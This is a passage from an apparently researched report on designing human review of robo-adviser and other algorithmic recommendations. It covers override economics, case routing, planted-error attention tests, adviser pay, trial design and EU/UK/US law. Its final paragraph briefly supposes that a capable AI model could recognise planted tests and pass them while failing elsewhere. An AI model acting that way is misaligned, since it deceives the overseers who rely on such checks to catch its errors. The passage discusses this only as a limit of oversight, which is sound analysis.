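A reviewer who is weaker than the software overall can still improve accuracy by being right more often than the software when the two disagree. If an adviser is worse than the software on most clients but overrides only 5% of cases and is right in 70% of those, accuracy rises by 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.30), or two percentage points. The German bankers overrode the software far more often and were right slightly less than half the time when they did, so they did not measurably improve accuracy.

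Newer lending studies suggest when disagreement is useful. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that soft information and well-aligned incentives matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with the information systems researcher Tian Lu, describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. These results narrow the meta-analysis's finding rather than contradict it, because its average covers many experiments, and only some of the reviewers in them had something to add.

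### What carries over to portfolios

Financial advisers have one clear advantage over the judges in the bail study: they can question a client at length. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. But conversation doesn't guarantee good overrides, since the hiring managers interviewed their applicants and still made poor exceptions.

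Advisers get much worse feedback than suppliers or employers do. A supplier finds out within a month or two whether a customer has paid, and half of the workers who quit had left within just over three months. The result of a portfolio override is mostly market noise for years. An adviser who cuts a client's stocks just before a crash will remember it as good judgement, and she is unlikely to see evidence against that soon afterwards.

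Slow feedback also makes it hard for a firm to identify which advisers to trust. If an adviser has 170 clients and has overridden 10% of their portfolios, the firm has 17 accounts to learn from. Under the assumptions that gave 171 years for a single account, detecting her skill would take about 10 years if the overrides were unrelated bets, and about 26 years if the correlation between them were just 0.1. The bail researchers had around 610 cases per judge and still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. They could tell that roughly one judge in ten beat the algorithm, but they generally could not identify which judges did.

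The right answer is also harder to define for a portfolio than for bail. Bail judges in that city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, which gave the researchers a single, measurable goal. Angelova and colleagues note that their approach is difficult to apply where decision-makers may pursue several aims, as in sentencing or college admissions. Choosing a portfolio is that kind of decision, since the right choice depends partly on how the client feels about risk.

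Applied to portfolios, the bail method could detect an adviser who picks bad funds, but not whether the adviser chose a suitable level of risk for the client. The method compares judges at the same release rate, so it would compare portfolios at the same level of risk. When the adviser moves the client from 80% to 60% in stocks, the fair comparison would be the algorithm's own 60% portfolio. If both hold the same four index funds, they are identical, and the method finds no effect. It would treat the change in risk as a matter of preference, just as it treats a judge's leniency. Yet for a client who may soon be out of work, changing the level of risk is the purpose of the override.

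The findings on incentives apply most directly to wealth management. The lenders studied by Costello and colleagues seem to have used their discretion to win business from competitors, which led to worse credit. Advisers whose pay depends on keeping clients have a similar reason to pander to them. Chen and colleagues find that conflicts of interest reduce what loan officers add, even though those officers had useful information, which is a warning for wealth management too.

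Reviewers also respond to who will get the blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, and suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can deflect some of the blame if the release goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

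An adviser could follow the software's proposal to avoid blame in the same way. If a client complains about a loss, "the system recommended it" is an easier defence than "I thought you should have less in stocks". This would discourage good overrides along with bad ones. But advisers also want to keep clients happy, which encourages overrides. A hybrid firm could therefore end up with too few overrides based on what advisers know and too many meant to please clients, while its overall override rate would look normal.

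## How should human review of AI recommendations be designed?

Reviewers should override an algorithm only when the expected gain from their private information exceeds the expected loss from their own errors. In the bail, hiring and lending studies, overrides mostly helped when people had relevant information the algorithm lacked. A hybrid firm can't see what its advisers know, but it can decide which cases they review, what they have to write down and how it pays them.

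### When is an override worth making?

Let *p* be the probability that the adviser is right about the fact behind the override. *G* is what the client gains if the adviser is right, *L* is what she loses if the adviser is wrong, and *c* is the cost of the extra work. The adviser should

**override if *p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L* + *c*, which means if *p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*G* + *L*).**

For the 45-year-old with $200,000 discussed earlier, the algorithm proposes 80% in stocks, but an adviser who suspects that she is about to lose her job wants 60%. This example assumes that 80% is best for her if her job is safe and 40% is best if she is about to lose it. By the cost formula applied earlier to the Korean pension savers, holding 60% costs her the equivalent of $250 a year if her job is safe. If she is about to lose it, the 80% portfolio costs her $2,000 a year and the 60% portfolio $500, so the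 override saves her $1,500. If the extra work costs $100, the adviser should override when *p*, the probability that she is about to lose her job, is above (250 + 100) / (1,500 + 250), or 20%.

That test is harder to pass than it looks because most clients keep their jobs. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 clients are about to lose theirs. A careful adviser spots 30 of them and wrongly suspects 95 others, so *p* is 30/125, or 24%. A careless adviser spots the same 30 but wrongly suspects 190 others, which lowers *p* to 14%. The table also shows the effect of requiring a colleague to sign each override, assuming this costs $50 a case and blocks 80% of the mistaken overrides and 10% of the good ones.

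| Per 1,000 clients | Good overrides | Mistaken overrides | Net gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful adviser | 30 | 95 | $8,750 |
| Careful adviser, second signature | 27 | 19 | $17,000 |
| Careless adviser | 30 | 190 | −$24,500 |
| Careless adviser, second signature | 27 | 38 | −$2,000 |

These figures are invented, but they show how much the value of human review depends on false alarms. Requiring a second signature improves the results of both advisers, but the careless adviser's review is still not worthwhile because the firm pays for 220 checks to get 27 good overrides.

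The rule becomes stricter if overrides are scarce, for example because the colleagues who sign them have little time. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed period. If *V*(τ, *k*) is the total benefit the caseworker can expect with τ cases to go and *k* overrides left, an override is worth using only if its gain is at least

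***V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1),**

which is the value of saving it for later. With two clients to go and one override left, this is simply the average gain available on the last client. Suppose half of all clients would gain nothing from an override. If each of the others would gain $400, the average is $200, and the adviser should use the override on the first client who would benefit. If nine in ten of the others would gain $100 and one in ten would gain $3,100, the average is still $200, but now the adviser should pass over a $100 gain and wait.

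Pokharel and colleagues prove that the best override rate depends on how the value of corrections is distributed, not on the size of the stakes. Private facts about wealth clients probably lead to many small corrections and a few very valuable ones. A quarterly cap on overrides could leave an adviser with none for a client who loses her job in the last week of the quarter. Restricting the acceptable reasons for overrides seems safer than limiting their number. In Pokharel and colleagues' data on homelessness services in St. Louis, caseworkers overrode most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing schedules may explain this.

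### Which cases should a person see?

The best evidence on routing comes from a fact-checking experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked Americans to judge whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

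If the AI's probability is *x*, following it gives the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. When *x* was 50%, following the AI gave the right answer 50% of the time, while people who had seen its answer were right 62% of the time. When *x* was below 33% or above 69%, these people did worse than if they had followed the AI. The best policy was therefore to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the rest to people.

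In a follow-up test, that policy was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who made every decision with the AI's help. Routing also cut the average human time per statement by 55%. Hiding the AI's probability from people barely changed their accuracy on the uncertain cases.

A wealth manager can't copy this directly. A robo-adviser usually produces a portfolio without a probability, and even a confidence score wouldn't reflect facts missing from the questionnaire, such as that a client is about to lose her job. So the firm needs other reasons to send a case to a person, such as contradictory answers, large holdings elsewhere or a big tax bill on selling old funds. It could also ask every client whether she expects her income or spending to change soon.

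These triggers will still miss some clients, so the firm should also send reviewers a small random sample of ordinary cases, perhaps 2%. Most of these reviews will find nothing, but without them the firm would never learn what its triggers miss.

### Should the reviewer judge before seeing the AI's answer?

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's recommendation keeps their opinion independent and gives the firm a record of it. The bankers in the German experiment did this. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) went further by showing people the algorithm's answer only when it seemed likely to help.

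In one experiment, 1,096 online participants estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Everyone first made an estimate on their own. In one group, a second model then controlled whether participants saw the algorithm's estimate, based on the case and the participant's initial estimate. It showed them the algorithm's estimate 37% of the time. On a score where 1 is perfect and large errors count most, this group averaged 0.781, compared with 0.770 for participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own and 0.719 for those who never saw it. The algorithm alone scored 0.80.

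People also accepted advice more readily when they saw it less often, in 74% of cases compared with 31%. But they failed to flag 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms, compared with 42% in the group that always saw the estimate. A design can therefore raise average accuracy while making the most serious errors more common.

Asking for an independent opinion takes time on every case and may add little information. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a statistical model combining people's stated probabilities with the AI's in the best possible way would be 75.3% accurate, hardly better than the 74.9% from routing alone. For a random tenth of clients, a hybrid firm could ask advisers to write down a stock share before seeing the software's proposal. That would be enough to find out whether their independent judgement differs from the software's, and whether it fades as they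 get used to the software.

### What should happen if nobody acts?

For most clients, the standard portfolio should take effect unless someone changes it. In the British experiment with ten weekly decisions, putting good advice into effect by default roughly halved the remaining losses. For flagged cases, the default should be to wait, because the firm already has a reason to doubt the proposal. The client's money may sit in cash during the wait, so the firm needs a deadline of a few days and a cautious temporary portfolio.

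An automatic default also makes it hard to tell agreement from inattention, because an adviser who checks a proposal and accepts it leaves the same record as one who never opens it. People do pay less attention when software's output seems certain. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was certain than when it was most uncertain.

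A wealth manager could test whether advisers are paying attention by adding fictional clients whose proposals contain a serious error, such as 90% in stocks for someone who needs the money next year. Airports sometimes test screeners in a similar way, by inserting the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag. The share of planted errors that advisers catch would measure their attention much sooner than market returns could. The test would waste some of the advisers' effort, though, and they may get better at spotting fake clients than at spotting real errors.

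### What should an override require?

Often the adviser should correct the client's data and let the software recalculate instead of replacing the portfolio. If the adviser learns that the 45-year-old owns $100,000 of her employer's shares and enters them, the software should lower the account to 70% in stocks without anyone choosing that number. It then treats her like any other client with the same holdings. But the firm has to save her original answers, or the record won't show the change.

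When the software has no field for a relevant fact, the adviser should have to give a reason that someone can check later, such as "her contract ends in March" rather than "improves diversification." A short list of reason codes would separate the client's circumstances (outside assets, tax, planned spending and changes in income) from the client's own request and the adviser's view of the market. Market views should normally go to the firm's investment committee, because if one is right it applies to every client.

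Written reasons take time, and advisers will learn which codes attract the fewest questions. None of the studies of advisers described so far tested a second signature, so the case for one rests on calculations like those in the table. A firm could require a second signature only for large changes in risk, where mistakes cost the most, and hide the first adviser's name from the colleague who signs.

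### Who should decide, and how should the firm pay them?

The person who reassures a client usually shouldn't be able to change the client's level of risk alone. Yang and colleagues found that a banker's involvement made advice more persuasive but not more accurate, and Vanguard's better advisers kept more clients without changing their portfolios. Advisers therefore don't seem to need to override the algorithm to reassure clients. An adviser who does both jobs may also be tempted to change the level of risk just to please the client.

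Splitting these roles would let the client's adviser gather facts and correct data, while a reviewer who has never met the client decides on larger changes. But some information would be lost. An adviser may notice that a client sounds frightened but be unable to explain it in a way that convinces a stranger. Clients may also think less of an adviser who has to ask permission, though no study has tested this. A sensible compromise is to let advisers make small changes alone.

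Advisers' pay should not depend on retention, client satisfaction or the number of overrides. It also shouldn't depend on the returns of overridden portfolios, because luck would affect those returns far more than skill for years. The firm could pay a salary plus a modest bonus for catching planted errors and for giving reasons that turn out to be true. The bonus has to stay small because advisers might otherwise avoid good overrides whose reasons are hard to prove. The firm should also count it as an error when an adviser accepts a proposal that a note in the file plainly contradicts. Otherwise, following the software will always be the safe choice for the adviser.

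Feedback may matter as much as pay. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants ignored good advice mainly because they overrated their own information. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. This suggests that showing advisers a record of their own past mistakes would help more than telling them how good the software is. But the participants were amateurs, and earlier work found the opposite in radiologists, who judged their own abilities well and gave the AI too little weight.

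### A trial that a firm could run

A firm with 50,000 clients and 300 advisers could test most of this. For every client, it would save the answers she gives before speaking to anyone, the software's first proposal, each later correction and the final portfolio. It would also start a shadow portfolio that follows the first proposal.

The firm would then randomly choose 150 advisers who may override and 150 who may only correct data, and assign new clients to advisers at random. Schechtman and colleagues recommend random assignment of advisers, along with written records of how people interpret and act on the software's recommendations. The firm has a duty to each client, so it can't leave anyone in an unsuitable portfolio for the sake of an experiment. Advisers who can't override would send urgent cases to a central reviewer, and the firm would still count those clients in their original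 group when it analyzes the results.

Over one year, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in client departures from 4% to 4.8%. The baseline comes from Vanguard's hybrid service, where about 4% of clients left in their first year. The calculation assumes that clients of the same adviser behave slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.01, so each group of 25,000 provides about as much information as 9,400 unrelated people.

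Effects on returns would take much longer to detect. If advisers override 10% of portfolios, the firm gets 2,500 overridden accounts. Under the earlier assumptions, with a correlation of 0.1 between the bets, an effect of 0.3 points a year would take about 17 years to distinguish from luck. Serious harm, such as a loss of 0.8 points a year, would take about two and a half years.

The main early outcome should be whether advisers' stated reasons for overriding recommendations were true. After a year, an auditor could check a random sample of 400 overrides and estimate the share with a true reason to within about five percentage points. The auditor should also examine 400 portfolios that nobody changed, to find overrides that advisers should have made but didn't.

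Before the trial starts, the firm should publish the main outcomes it will measure. Afterwards it should publish the override rate for each reason, the share of reasons that proved correct, the average gap between real and shadow portfolios after fees, and where departing clients took their money. Firms have a reason not to do this, since a published finding that overrides cost clients money would be very useful to a client's lawyer. A regulator could make such trials more likely by collecting results from several firms and publishing them without naming the firms.

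### Does the law require useful review?

Current law requires at most that a human reviewer be able to intervene, without requiring evidence that the interventions help. Some of the best-known rules probably don't cover ordinary investment advice.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the Act's list of high-risk uses as exhaustive, and investment advice isn't on it. The closest entry covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. Under the draft, that entry doesn't cover software that assesses whether a product suits a customer, as long as the software plays no part in judging credit. The draft also says that buying stocks and securities is not an essential service, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes in its summary.

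Pensions are less clear. Another entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the draft the European Commission released for comment on 19 May 2026 extends this to some personal pension products. Software that only chooses funds inside a pension probably does neither, but pension providers should check the final wording. Under the draft, a firm can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by involving a person, because that doesn't change what the system is for.

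An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has also delayed the AI Act's duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline confirms. Systems already on the market before December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An existing robo-advice service might therefore stay exempt for years, even if the final guidelines did include robo-advice.

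Where the duty does apply, the system's design must enable overseers to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Another article requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight must aim to reduce risk, but Article 14 sets no test of whether it does. Oversight by reviewers who made decisions worse, as most of the bail judges did, could therefore satisfy the article. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance.

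Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, instead gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, but even then the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. It is debatable whether a portfolio the client accepted herself counts as an automated decision. If it does, the article mostly gives her access to a person on request, not a review of every proposal. Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

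Since 5 February 2026, Britain has loosened its version of the rules on automated decisions, moving from a general ban with exceptions towards permission with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The law firm Travers Smith, in *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, interprets this to mean that a decision falls outside these rules if a reviewer has discretion to change it, but not if the reviewer merely rubber-stamps it.

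That test checks whether reviewers have real power, not whether their judgement is good, so the hiring managers whose exceptions led to shorter stays would pass it easily. The definition of "meaningful" may still change. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises firms to watch for further legislation on it, and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), updated its draft guidance in March 2026 in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. A log of proposals, reasons and overrides would be good evidence that a firm's reviewers do more than sign off recommendations.

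American rules don't generally require a person to review a robo-adviser's portfolios. The firm owes clients its usual duties, and the SEC staff's 2017 guidance is mainly about disclosure. In 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have made firms remove certain conflicts of interest from predictive software. Under EU and British investment rules, the firm also remains fully responsible for checking that advice suits the client, even if it automates the check. This suitability requirement is arguably the most useful of these rules for clients, because it concerns the advice they get rather than who reviewed it.

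### Does the lesson hold for stronger AI?

A reviewer's advantage in judgement shrinks as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o in their fact-checking system with a web-connected GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They ran the new model on 5,000 statements and assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they had in 2024.

| Share of statements judged correctly | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
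|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's help | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best routing between AI and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people under that routing | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on everything slightly improved on the older model's accuracy but lowered the newer model's by more than three points. The best routing adds only 0.3 points to the newer model's accuracy. That model may be more accurate than the table suggests, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

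Human reviewers' advantage in private information may last longer than any advantage in judgement, but it isn't permanent either. A language model could interview the 45-year-old about her job, and some clients might tell it things they would hide from a person. If it does this well, the case for a human override in ordinary portfolios becomes weak. Clients would still have to state their goals, because predictive skill can't settle whether a client would rather retire early or leave money to her children. Someone also has to answer for the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A reviewer with two minutes per case and no real power to reject a recommendation is in that position, so responsibility should rest with whoever can change or stop the system.

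The most serious objection to judging human review by its average results is that its purpose may be to prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who costs clients a little every year could still be worth having if they prevent a large enough loss. Ordinary data can't show whether they do. Even if 25,000 clients go through a year without a catastrophic proposal, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 25,000. If each such failure cost a client $100,000, the expected loss would be up to $12 per client a year.

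The value of human review as protection is the failure rate times the loss per failure times the share of failures that reviewers catch. The firm can measure that share by planting errors. If advisers catch 60% of the planted errors, their protection is worth at most about $7 per client in this example, far less than the $400 that poor overrides might cost a client if they lowered her return by 0.2 points. If the possible losses were larger, the protection could easily be worth more than the overrides cost. The firm can also keep the protection and avoid the poor overrides by letting reviewers block a proposal that breaks clear safety limits but not replace it with their own.

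Case-by-case human review cannot prevent some failures. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A person checking one client at a time would not have helped, but automatic limits and a quick way to stop trading could have prevented most of the loss.

More capable AI also makes planted errors a weaker test. A portfolio algorithm behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking, and a reviewer can see its whole output on one page. A model that recognises tests, or whose work is too long or difficult to follow, could pass every planted check and still fail elsewhere. Its recommendations may also have no market price, so nobody could calculate afterwards how they would have turned out unchanged.
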